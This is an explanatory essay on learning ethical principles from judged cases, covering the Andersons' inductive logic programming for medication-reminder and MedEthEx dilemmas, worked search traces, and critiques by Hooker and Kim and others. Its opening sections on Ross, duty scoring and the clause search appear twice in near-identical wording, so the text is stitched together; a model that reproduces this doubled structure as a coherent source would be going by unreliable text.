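# Choosing and generating training cases for learning ethical principles

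## What is a training case, and what does a rule learner do with it?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take ethical considerations into account. Some researchers write the ethical rules by hand. Others collect people's judgments about particular dilemmas and have a program search for a rule that agrees with them. Each training case for such a program describes a choice between two actions and records a judgment of which is ethically preferable. The program has little other information, so the rule it finds depends heavily on which dilemmas people thought to write down.

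Much of this work comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. They started from a gap in an older ethical theory.

### Why learn a rule from cases

The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that ethics consists of several duties, none of them absolute. He listed seven: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm, and improve oneself. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Most people would break a trivial promise to prevent a serious injury, and Ross's theory can explain why that is right, because the duty to prevent the injury is stronger than the duty to keep the promise.

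Ross's theory of prima facie duties cannot explain how to tell, in general, which duty is stronger. Ross left that to intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, because they can always call the convenient duty the important one. The theory also gives no usable answer when an action is right according to one duty and wrong according to another.

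Ross thought that people could often see what was right in a particular case. He wrote that "moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", and the Andersons took the word "data" more or less literally. If ethicists agree on enough particular cases, a program might infer from them the procedure for weighing duties that nobody has managed to state. In *Robot Be Good*, their Scientific American article for general readers, the Andersons argue that ethicists are more likely to agree about the narrow settings where robots work than about ethics in general, and that machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree.

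Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, doubt that the data are good enough. They point out that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of the situation, and that professional ethicists may be no more reliable than anyone else. (Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions.) They also think keeping machines out of contested cases is too easy a solution, since a machine that declines to choose has still made a choice. Rule learning doesn't remove these problems, because the learner takes the judgments as given and builds the bad ones into its rule along with the good.

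The Andersons favor an explicit rule over a neural network, which could also learn from judged examples, because they want a robot's designers to be able to trace a decision to the part of the rule that produced it, and from there to the cases behind it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, add that rule learners can work from few examples, which helps because agreed ethical verdicts are scarce.

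### From a story to three numbers

In one of the Andersons' examples, a robot reminds patients to take their medication. A doctor has prescribed a medication that will make a patient a little more comfortable if he takes it at a certain time. The robot reminds him, but he doesn't want to take it. Should the robot notify the overseer, typically a physician?

The Andersons hold that it should not, because the benefit is small, refusing does no harm, and the patient is a competent adult. To make this case usable by a program, a person first identifies the ethically relevant properties of the choice, called features, and records the degree to which each action has them. Each feature creates a duty to increase or reduce it. If the duty is to reduce the feature, the sign of the degree is reversed, so an action with one degree of harm scores −1 on the duty to avoid harm. The degree is left unchanged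 for features to be increased, such as respect for autonomy.

Anderson and colleagues used a scale in 2006 on which −2 means a serious violation of a duty, 0 means the duty is not at stake, and +2 means the fullest satisfaction of the duty. Hooker and Kim represent the reminder story on that scale as follows.

| Duty | Notify | Do not notify | Differential in favour of not notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
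| Avoid harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Respect autonomy | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The learner works with the duty differentials in the last column. Each differential is how much better one action satisfies a duty than the other does. Here they are (0, −2, 4), so not notifying is two points worse for the patient's comfort and four points better for his autonomy.

A rule learner also needs examples that the rule should reject, and these can be made from the positive cases without a second judgment. The relation it has to learn is "the first action is ethically preferable to the second". The pair (do not notify, notify) makes that relation true, so (0, −2, 4) is a positive case. Swapping the two actions makes the relation false and flips every sign, so (0, 2, −4) is a negative case.

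The numbers are somebody's estimates of how much it matters to a patient that a robot reports him, not measurements. When Anderson and Anderson set up this domain themselves in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they let autonomy range only from −1 to +1, which would turn the same story into (0, −2, 2).

### How the search works

The Andersons call the learned rule a principle. It consists of one or more clauses, and it holds for a pair of actions if any clause holds. Each clause sets a lower bound on every duty differential:

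(Δharm avoided ≥ a and Δgood ≥ b and Δautonomy ≥ c) or (another set of bounds) or …

Here Δ is the first action's score minus the second's. A clause "covers" a case when the case meets all the clause's bounds. A principle is complete if it covers every positive training case and consistent if it covers no negative one.

The method for finding such a principle is inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. ILP systems can handle much richer rules than lists of lower bounds, but the Andersons argue that ethical preference doesn't need them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a paper on a program that builds principles in dialogue with an ethicist, describes the search step by step. The search starts with a clause that covers every case and tightens it only as far as needed to exclude the negative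 ones.

The reminder case is small enough to work through by hand. With scores from −2 to +2, a differential can range from −4 to 4, so the search starts with the bounds (−4, −4, −4). These correctly cover the positive case (0, −2, 4), but they also cover the negative case (0, 2, −4), so at least one bound has to rise.

- Raising the bound on harm is no use. Both cases have a 0 there, so any bound that shuts out the negative case shuts out the positive one too.
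- Raising the bound on doing good is worse, because the negative case has the higher number.
- Raising the bound on autonomy from −4 to −3 works at once. The negative case falls below it and the positive case stays well above.

The search stops there, with the complete and consistent principle that the first action is preferable if Δautonomy ≥ −3. This is nearly worthless as ethics, because any action counts as preferable unless the alternative is better for autonomy by the full four points. If two actions have equal autonomy scores, each is preferable to the other. But the single training case rules out only that four-point difference, and the algorithm has no basis for ruling out more.

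In the next dilemma, from the Andersons' healthcare paper, refusal is dangerous. Failing to notify scores −1 on avoiding harm and +1 on autonomy, notifying scores the reverse, and notifying is the right action. If doing good is not at stake, the positive case is (2, 0, −2) and the negative case is (−2, 0, 2). The old principle wrongly covers the negative case. Raising the lower bound on harm avoided to −1 excludes it, and the single clause "Δharm avoided ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −3" fits both dilemmas.

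Sometimes no single clause will do. The Andersons' published trace uses a car that can take control from its driver, with differentials for preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A driver who swerves around an object into a clear lane should keep control, which gives (0, 0, 2). A driver who keeps drifting out of lane for no visible reason should lose it, which gives (0, 2, −2). A clause that covers both can have no bound higher than (0, 0, −2), and (0, 0, −2) is precisely the negative case obtained by swapping the actions for the swerving driver. So the program tightens its first clause until no negative case is left, finds that it has lost the drifting driver, and opens another clause to cover him:

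(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

More cases produce more clauses. For medication reminders, the Andersons report a principle with three. One action is preferable to another if Δharm avoided ≥ 1, or if Δgood ≥ 3, or if it is not much worse on anything (Δharm avoided ≥ −1, Δgood ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1). This principle gives the verdicts the ethicists wanted for both the patient who declines a small comfort and the patient in danger. For the first patient, using the Andersons' narrower scale for autonomy, not notifying gives (0, −2, 2), which satisfies the last clause, and notifying gives (0, 2, −2), which satisfies none. For the second, notifying satisfies the clause on harm and not notifying satisfies none.

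Dyoub and colleagues describe the Andersons' medical programs as multiplying each duty by a weight and choosing the action with the largest total. That does not match the Andersons' own papers, where they argue that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. The two methods respond differently when every differential in a case is doubled. A weighted sum gives the same verdict, but a clause such as Δgood ≥ 3 fails at 2 and holds at 4.

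It also bears on another of Hooker and Kim's objections. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please thousands of shareholders, and argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at something like −10,001 to outweigh the total benefit. This problem does not arise for a principle made of lower bounds, because it never adds the duties together. But a similar problem remains, because under a clause like Δgood ≥ 3, a large enough benefit is sufficient to favor jailing her, however low the autonomy score.

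### What never reaches the learner

When the search begins, the program has only three integers and a sign, without the story behind them. A patient who says "later" because he is in the middle of a conversation may well receive the same scores as a patient who has thought it over and refuses, and the program then can't distinguish the two cases. According to Scientific American, the robot calculates these scores, its duty levels, after the overseer enters the greatest harm and benefit at stake and how long each would take to arrive or lapse. If the overseer underestimates the harm, the robot will apply the principle correctly but to the wrong numbers.

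## What is a training case, and what does a rule learner do with it?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose behaviour takes ethical considerations into account. Some researchers write the ethical rules by hand. Others collect people's judgments about particular dilemmas and have a program search for a rule that fits those judgments. The program learns from training cases, each of which describes a choice between two actions and states which one was judged ethically preferable. It has little other information, so the rule it finds depends heavily on which dilemmas people thought to write down.

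Much of this work comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. They started from a gap in an older ethical theory.

### Why learn a rule from cases

The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that ethics consists of several duties, and he listed seven: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm, and improve oneself. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Most people would break a trivial promise to prevent a serious injury, and Ross's theory can explain why that is right.

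Ross's theory of prima facie duties gives no general way to tell which duty is stronger, and Ross left that to intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, because they can always say the convenient duty is the most important. An action may also be right according to one duty and wrong according to another, and then the theory gives no usable answer.

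Ross thought that people could often see what was right in a particular case. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, quote his remark that "moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", and the Andersons took the word "data" more or less literally. If ethicists agree on enough particular cases, a program might recover from them the weighing procedure that Ross never stated. In *Robot Be Good*, an article in Scientific American, the Andersons argue that ethicists are more likely to agree about the narrow settings where robots work than about ethics in general, and that machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree.

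Hooker and Kim doubt that the data are good enough. They point out that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details, and that professional ethicists may be no more reliable than anyone else. (Their support for the second point is indirect, because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not test their intuitions.) They also think that keeping machines out of contested cases is too easy an answer, since a machine that declines to choose has still made a choice. Using a rule learner does not resolve these objections, because it takes the judgments as given and builds the bad ones into the rule along with the good ones.

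A neural network could also learn from judged examples, but the Andersons want an explicit rule so that people can point to the part that produced a decision, and from there to the cases it was learned from. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) add in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that rule learners can work from few examples, which is useful because examples are scarce in ethics.

### From a story to three numbers

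In one of the Andersons' examples, a robot reminds patients to take their medication. A doctor has prescribed something that will make a patient a little more comfortable if he takes it at a certain time. The robot reminds him, but he doesn't want to take the medication. Should the robot notify the overseer, typically a physician?

The Andersons hold that it should not, because the benefit is small, refusing does no harm, and the patient is a competent adult. To turn this case into data a program can use, a person first picks out the ethically relevant properties of the choice, called features, and records the degree to which each action has them. Each feature creates a duty either to increase it or to reduce it. Harm is a feature to reduce, so an action with one degree of harm scores −1 on the duty to avoid harm. Respect for autonomy is a feature to increase, so an action's score on that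 duty has the same sign as the recorded degree.

Anderson and colleagues used a scale in 2006 on which −2 means a serious violation of a duty, 0 means the duty is not at stake, and +2 means the fullest satisfaction of the duty. Hooker and Kim use numbers like these to represent the reminder story.

| Duty | Notify | Do not notify | Differential in favour of not notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
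| Do good | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Respect autonomy | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The learner works with the duty differentials in the last column. A duty differential is how much better one action satisfies a duty than the other does. Here the three differentials are (0, −2, 4), so not notifying is two points worse for the patient's comfort and four points better for his autonomy.

A rule learner also needs examples of what the rule should reject, and these can be made from the positive cases without any further ethical judgment. The relation it has to learn is "the first action is ethically preferable to the second". This relation holds for the pair (do not notify, notify), so (0, −2, 4) is a positive case. Swapping the two actions makes the relation false and flips every sign, so (0, 2, −4) is a negative case.

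The numbers are less exact than they look in a table. Anderson and Anderson's own version of this domain, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, lets autonomy range only from −1 to +1, which would turn the same story into (0, −2, 2). On either scale, the autonomy figure is somebody's estimate of how much it matters to a patient that a robot reports him.

### How the search works

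The Andersons call the learned rule a principle. It consists of one or more clauses, and it holds for a pair of actions if any clause holds. Each clause sets a lower bound on every duty differential:

(Δharm avoided ≥ a and Δgood ≥ b and Δautonomy ≥ c) or (another set of bounds) or …

Δ is the first action's score minus the second's. A clause "covers" a case when the case meets all the clause's bounds. A principle is complete if it covers every positive training case and consistent if it covers no negative one.

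The method for finding such a principle is inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. ILP systems can handle much richer rules than lists of lower bounds, but the Andersons argue that ethical preference doesn't need them. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a paper on a program that builds principles in dialogue with an ethicist, sets out the search step by step. The program starts with a clause that covers every case and tightens it until it covers no negative ones.

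The reminder case is small enough to do by hand. Scores run from −2 to +2, so a differential can be anything from −4 to 4, and the search starts with the lower bounds (−4, −4, −4). These cover the positive case (0, −2, 4), but they also wrongly cover the negative case (0, 2, −4), so the learner has to raise a bound. Raising the bound on harm can't separate the cases, because both have a 0 there. Raising the bound on doing good would exclude the positive case first, because its value is lower. Raising the bound on autonomy from −4 to −3 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one.

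The search stops there, with the complete and consistent principle that the first action is preferable if Δautonomy ≥ −3. This principle is nearly useless as ethics, because it makes any action preferable to any other unless the other is better for autonomy by the full four points. If two actions have equal autonomy scores, each is preferable to the other. One case rules out very little, and the algorithm rules out no more than its cases require.

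In the next example, from Anderson and Anderson, refusal is dangerous. Failing to notify scores −1 on avoiding harm and +1 on autonomy, notifying scores the reverse, and notifying is the right action. If doing good is not at stake, the positive case is (2, 0, −2) and the negative case is (−2, 0, 2). The old principle wrongly covers the negative case. Raising the lower bound on Δharm avoided to −1 excludes that case, and the single clause "Δharm avoided ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −3" fits both this example and the earlier one.

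Sometimes no single clause will do. The trace that Anderson and Anderson published uses a car that can take control from its driver, with differentials for preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A driver who swerves around an object into a clear lane should keep control, which gives (0, 0, 2). A driver who keeps drifting out of lane with nothing in the way should lose it, which gives (0, 2, −2). A clause that covers both can have no bounds higher than (0, 0, −2), and (0, 0, −2) is precisely the negative case that comes from swapping the actions for the swerving driver. So the program tightens its clause until no negative case is left, finds that it has lost the drifting driver, and opens another clause to cover him:

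(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

Anderson and Anderson report a principle for medication reminders with three clauses. One action is preferable to another if Δharm avoided ≥ 1, or if Δgood ≥ 3, or if it is not much worse on anything (Δharm avoided ≥ −1, Δgood ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1). For the patient who declines a small comfort, not notifying gives (0, −2, 2) on Anderson and Anderson's narrower scale for autonomy, which satisfies the third clause. Notifying gives (0, 2, −2), which satisfies none. For the patient in danger, notifying satisfies the clause on harm and not notifying satisfies none. Both results match the ethicists' judgments.

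Dyoub and colleagues describe the Andersons' medical programs as multiplying each duty by a weight and choosing the action with the largest total. This does not match the Andersons' own papers, where they argue that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact. Doubling every differential in a case does not change the verdict of a weighted sum, but it can change whether a clause holds. For example, Δgood ≥ 3 fails at 2 and holds at 4.

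The distinction also affects another objection from Hooker and Kim. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to boost its share price, and argue that with ten thousand beneficiaries the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the total benefit. A principle made of lower bounds never adds the duties together, so it requires no such calculation. But under a clause like Δgood ≥ 3, a large enough benefit would be enough on its own to justify jailing her, however low the autonomy score.

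### What never reaches the learner

When the search begins, the program has only three integers and a positive or negative label for each case, without the story behind them. A patient who says "later" because he is in the middle of a conversation may well receive the same scores as one who has thought it over and refuses, and the program would then treat them as the same case. In the working robot, according to Scientific American, the overseer enters the greatest harm and benefit at stake, how long the harm would take to occur and how long the benefit would last, and the robot computes its duty levels from those. If the overseer underestimates the harm, the robot will apply its principle to the wrong duty levels, even if the principle is sound.

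A feature that nobody encoded is harder to notice. Suppose the robot's e-mail to the overseer reveals something the patient wanted to keep private. If the encoding has no duty to protect privacy, notifying still scores (0, 1, −2). Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe one way to detect such gaps. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the encoding must lack a feature or a finer degree of one, and the ethicist has to supply it. This method works only if somebody enters both cases.

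Nothing flags the situations that nobody entered. The principle will often give verdicts on them anyway, which the Andersons call provisional. Even the two reminder cases fit more than one rule: the single clause found above, and also "Δharm avoided ≥ 1 or Δautonomy ≥ 3". Both rules are complete and consistent, and both belong to the hypothesis space, the set of all rules the learner can express. But they disagree about two actions that differ only in that one avoids slightly more harm, (1, 0, 0). The two-clause rule picks the less harmful action. The one-clause rule makes each action preferable to the other, because a differential of −1 on harm avoided still meets its bound.

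### Where further cases come from

Another case would settle it, and the Andersons expect to need more cases as they go. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* credits the American philosopher John Rawls with inspiring their answer to Ross's problem. In 1951 Rawls outlined a decision procedure for ethics that moves back and forth between particular cases and general principles, an approach now called reflective equilibrium. In the Andersons' version, a program abstracts a principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The researchers then test the principle on further cases and refine it where it conflicts with the ethicists' judgment. The program itself only goes from cases to principles, because it has to fit every judgment it receives. An ethicist who decides that the principle is right and an earlier judgment was mistaken must change the case herself.

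Experts can supply the further cases, as they did for MedEthEx, the Andersons' adviser on medical dilemmas. A program can also generate them by altering a feature or two of an existing case to find out whether the judgment changes. Or the learner can make an active query, which means finding a case whose answer would eliminate some of the remaining rules and asking a person to judge it. For the two reminder rules, (1, 0, 0) is such a case. Almost anyone would choose the less harmful action, and that answer leaves only the two-clause rule.

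## What can be learned from a few expert-supplied cases?

MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases judged by experts. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) introduced the system as a prototype for guiding health workers, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson and colleagues) prints all the system's cases and clauses. The domain is small enough that a reader can check by hand how much of the principle came from the experts' judgments and how much from the program's defaults.

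### The eighteen situations

A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment is not an option.

The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which lists avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. MedEthEx leaves out justice. Three facts about the patient then fix all the scores:

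- The treatment would prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm. If the harm is severe, accepting the refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm and trying again scores +2. If there is some harm, the scores are −1 and +1.
- The treatment would improve the patient's quality of life not at all, somewhat or significantly. The scores for doing good work the same way.
- The refusal is fully autonomous or it isn't. Accepting it scores +2 if it is and +1 if it isn't. Trying again scores −1 either way.

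Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible situations.

The third fact takes the most judgment to establish. A fully autonomous patient understands his condition and what will probably happen without treatment. He is free of external constraints, such as family pressure or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear. MedEthEx asks its user questions designed with ethicists' help and converts the answers into a score of 1 or 2, which is the only information about the patient's state of mind that the principle uses.

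### Four patients and four clauses

The first patient has an infection that will probably kill him without an antibiotic. He refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. His decision is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it.

The second patient has a virus that will clear up on its own, and he refuses a drug that could only ease some of the symptoms. He has heard false rumours that the drug is unsafe, so his decision is not fully autonomous, but too little is at stake to justify trying to change his mind.

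The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The worker should try again.

The fourth patient has a large benign growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks he is depressed and that the operation could vastly improve his life. The doctor should try again to persuade him.

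As duty differentials in favour of the correct action, the four cases look like this:

| Patient | Correct action | Δharm avoided | Δgood | Δautonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious refusal | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. False rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Denial of cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Facial growth | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Swapping the actions gives four negative cases. From these eight examples, the program learned four clauses, one for each patient. The last column below counts the situations outside the training set that each clause is the first to cover.

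| Clause | Δharm avoided at least | Δgood at least | Δautonomy at least | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 5 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

A bound of −4 excludes nothing. Each of the other bounds is just high enough to exclude some negative case, most clearly in the second clause. There, the bound of −1 on harm excludes accepting the cancer patient's refusal (−2, −2, 2), the bound of −3 on doing good excludes accepting the fourth patient's refusal (0, −4, 2), and the bound of −1 on autonomy excludes trying again with the patient who believed the rumour (0, 2, −2).

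The fourth clause adds only the case of the patient it was learned from. It covers two other situations, in which the treatment would also prevent harm, but the third clause already covers those.

Under this principle, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a significant improvement in the patient's quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. Applying the clauses to all eighteen situations, with the actions in both orders, always makes exactly one action preferable, so the principle is consistent within this dilemma.

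### Why four cases were enough

The first patient's case is the hardest one in which to accept a fully autonomous refusal, because both the harm and the lost benefit are as large as the scale allows. If the worker should accept that refusal, she should also accept a fully autonomous refusal when less is at stake, so this one judgment settles nine situations.

The other three patients divide up the nine situations in which the refusal is not fully autonomous:

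| | No improvement in quality of life | Some improvement | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept | Accept (patient 2) | Try again (patient 4) |
| **Some harm** | Try again* | Try again (patient 3) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again* | Try again | Try again |

The same kind of reasoning fills most of the empty squares. If the worker should try again with the third patient, she should also try again when the harm or the benefit is greater than in his case. Altogether, the four judgments determine the answer in twelve of the fourteen situations outside the training set.

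The verdicts in the two squares with an asterisk don't follow from the training cases. In both squares, the treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life. The third patient's treatment would do some of each, so his case doesn't show whether preventing harm would have been enough alone. The program outputs "try again" because, as Anderson and colleagues explain, their implementation constrains as few duties as it can. Bounds on harm and autonomy were enough to exclude every negative case, so it set no bound on doing good. A third clause that also required Δgood ≥ 1 would fit the training cases equally well and give no verdict in either square.

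This matters for Anderson and colleagues' claim that the principle supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. Their reason is that any harm justifies trying again, but only a significant loss of benefit does. But the four judgments also fit a rule that accepts the refusal in both marked squares. Under that rule, the worker would press a patient when only a significant benefit was at stake but not when only severe harm was, which is roughly the reverse of Ross's view. Hardly anyone would endorse that rule, and the team plainly thought "try again" was right in both squares, because it counts those answers as correct. The support for Ross therefore comes from what the team already believed about those two situations and from a default in the search.

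The four cases were still well chosen. Eighteen situations can be labeled "accept" or "try again" in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways. If higher stakes never make trying again less justified, and a more autonomous refusal never makes it more justified, only 175 of these assignments remain. The four judgments reduce those to three, which differ only in the marked squares.

Other sets of four would have done much worse. Four fully autonomous refusals, for example, would leave at least twenty assignments open, because they give no information about patients whose autonomy is impaired. Of the 3,060 possible sets of four situations, exactly one would determine all eighteen verdicts. The team's set differs from it only in the third case, where the treatment would have to prevent some harm without improving the patient's quality of life. The paper doesn't explain how the team picked its four, but picking them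 this well requires a fairly good idea of the rule beforehand.

The cases also show why a weighted sum doesn't work here. For the third patient, two points of harm avoided plus two points of good outweigh two points of autonomy. Doubling every number doesn't change a weighted sum's verdict, so four points of harm avoided plus four of good would also outweigh four points of autonomy. But for the first patient, three points of autonomy outweigh four of harm avoided plus four of good. No fixed weights give both verdicts, unless respect for autonomy counts against an action. This result depends on the scale, since a weighted sum could fit all four cases if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2.

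Anderson and colleagues argue that their method is supported because a principle learned from four cases also gave the correct action in the other fourteen. But someone had to decide what the correct actions were, and the paper doesn't report that any ethicists judged those fourteen cases independently of the project. The Andersons later said that a consensus of ethicists had verified the answers, but also that they had assumed this consensus. Twelve of the fourteen verdicts follow from the training cases by simple comparison, so almost any sensible learner would have got them right. A stronger test would ask outside ethicists to judge the fourteen stories before seeing the rule. Their answers in the two marked squares would be the most informative.

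### The consensus filter

The judgments in MedEthEx came partly from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and partly from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to the paper, reflect a general consensus. Anderson and colleagues started with medicine partly because they needed agreed cases, and they thought ethicists agree more in medicine than in other areas of applied ethics.

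This filter removes more than the famous controversies. Experts are most likely to disagree when the duties on each side are closely balanced, and those are the cases that would show where one duty begins to outweigh another. MedEthEx largely avoids the problem because its scale is coarse. The patient with the virus would get slightly more comfortable, the patient with the growth might get his life back, and the scale has no level between these two benefits. On a ten-point scale, someone would have to decide at which point the doctor should start pressing the patient, and I would be surprised if every ethicist chose the same one.

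What experts agree on also changes over time. Anderson and colleagues note that the duty to respect autonomy reflects a recent shift away from a paternalistic model of medicine. Before that shift, doctors might well have agreed that the right choice was to keep trying with the first patient, and the program would have learned a principle from that judgment just as readily.

Even some of the agreed judgments are open to dispute. Hooker and Kim have general doubts about moral intuition that apply to any judged case, but they also examined one judgment in detail. In the medication-reminder example, the Andersons rely on Buchanan and Brock for the claim that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim found no justification for this claim in the book beyond Buchanan and Brock's expert opinion.

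They instead hold that an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with that person's coherent plan of action. The patient may prefer that the overseer not find out, but this preference is not a plan, and notifying the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. Notification could violate his autonomy if it led to the loss of privileges he planned to use, unless he had given informed consent to that arrangement when he entered the institution.

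On this account, notifying should score 0 for autonomy, where the Andersons record a violation. Since notifying also brings a small benefit, it would probably become the right action. Hooker and Kim's definition seems too narrow for medical ethics as most people understand it, because a patient whose nurse passes on something private may feel wronged even if the nurse has blocked none of his plans. But the disagreement shows how much a "consensus" case can depend on who was asked. It also raises the issue of prior consent, which decides the case for Hooker and Kim but which the Andersons' three duties don't cover.

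The scale bears on Hooker and Kim's complaint about the number of people affected. Anderson and colleagues do consider this number, but they combine it with the intensity and duration of an effect into a single level. Because the maximum level is 2, a severe harm to one person and a severe harm to a thousand could easily receive the same score. This problem doesn't arise in MedEthEx, because each of its cases concerns a single patient.

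Another objection is that the filter works against one of the Andersons' own aims. Hooker and Kim point out that the Andersons hope machine ethics will help with dilemmas that human ethicists cannot resolve, and a program that learns only from resolved dilemmas seems unlikely to help with them. The Andersons could answer that cases that ethicists agree on may yield a principle nobody had stated before, which might then settle a disputed case. But ethicists would have to trust the principle outside the cases that produced it, and the marked squares above are a reason for caution.

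The Andersons' reply that machines should not decide contested cases is more convincing for an adviser than for a robot, because an adviser can hand a difficult decision back to its user. Anderson and colleagues give this as a reason for building advisers first. However, contested cases are excluded only from training. MedEthEx assigns every new patient's case to one of eighteen situations and has a verdict for each, so it would not detect that ethicists disagree about a particular case.

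Another option is to keep the disagreement in the training cases. Standard ILP cannot do this, because no rule can both cover a case and exclude it. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) presents a learner that scores each candidate rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of examples that conflict with it. When two rules conflict, the learner keeps the one with the higher score.

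The ethical test used by Wang and colleagues consists of one message, in which a teenager tells a chatbot that he is sad and wants to die. People supply conflicting advice about how the chatbot should respond, some of it malicious. The program learned that the chatbot should restrain a user who wants to die, and the researchers count this as ethical because it agrees with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But the program's score only counts examples, so it would have kept the opposite rule if most of the advice had been malicious.

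The larger tests used data unrelated to ethics. In one, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 examples of activities such as meeting and fighting from a video data set and replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. On held-out examples, their learner's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.933 with 0.1% of the labels changed and 0.664 with 1% changed. The learner did better than the two simpler methods they compared it with, but if ethical judgments are similar, even a little disagreement could substantially reduce performance.

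### Cases from other experts

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi doubt that anyone can really grade the importance of a duty from −2 to 2. Their learners use plain facts about a situation, and each example labels an action as unethical or not, without comparing it to an alternative. The researchers wrote the examples themselves.

*Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, describes a program for checking whether customer-service employees follow their company's code of ethics. Such codes include principles like honesty and confidentiality but don't specify what these require in a particular conversation. In the main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee praises it as environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. The program receives five labelled answers, three unethical and two not, and learns that an answer is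 unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is not relevant.

Only one of the five answers has any content. The others are placeholders with names like "xxx" and facts already attached. All three unethical answers use a sensitive slogan and are irrelevant, while both acceptable answers are relevant and use no such slogan. A rule with either condition alone would therefore fit the examples equally well, and since the search is supposed to favour shorter rules, it is unclear why the program kept both. An example in which an employee calls a product environmentally friendly because the customer asked about that would show which condition matters, but the set doesn't include one.

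Two more scenarios add two rules, for a total of three. One forbids giving a client's information to another client who isn't authorised to have it, and the other forbids speaking badly of a competitor, even truthfully. Dyoub and colleagues report that learning all three rules took 9.4 seconds on a laptop, but they don't test the rules on any answers left out of training.

A chatbot version in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) shows how much one example can change a program's rules. The program receives six labelled exchanges in order and revises its rules as they arrive. The first is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, labelled unethical, and the program infers that every answer is unethical. The second is a claim with supporting evidence, labelled acceptable, and the program narrows its rule to claims without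 evidence.

The third exchange includes the claim that customers will become fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and it is labeled "not unethical". The program then adds a rule against spreading false beliefs but none against exploiting emotions. Yet one aim of Dyoub and colleagues was to teach the chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad. Perhaps they meant the fourth exchange as an ordinary emotional appeal, but the encoding uses the same term for ordinary appeals and manipulation. They leave testing in real conversations to future work.

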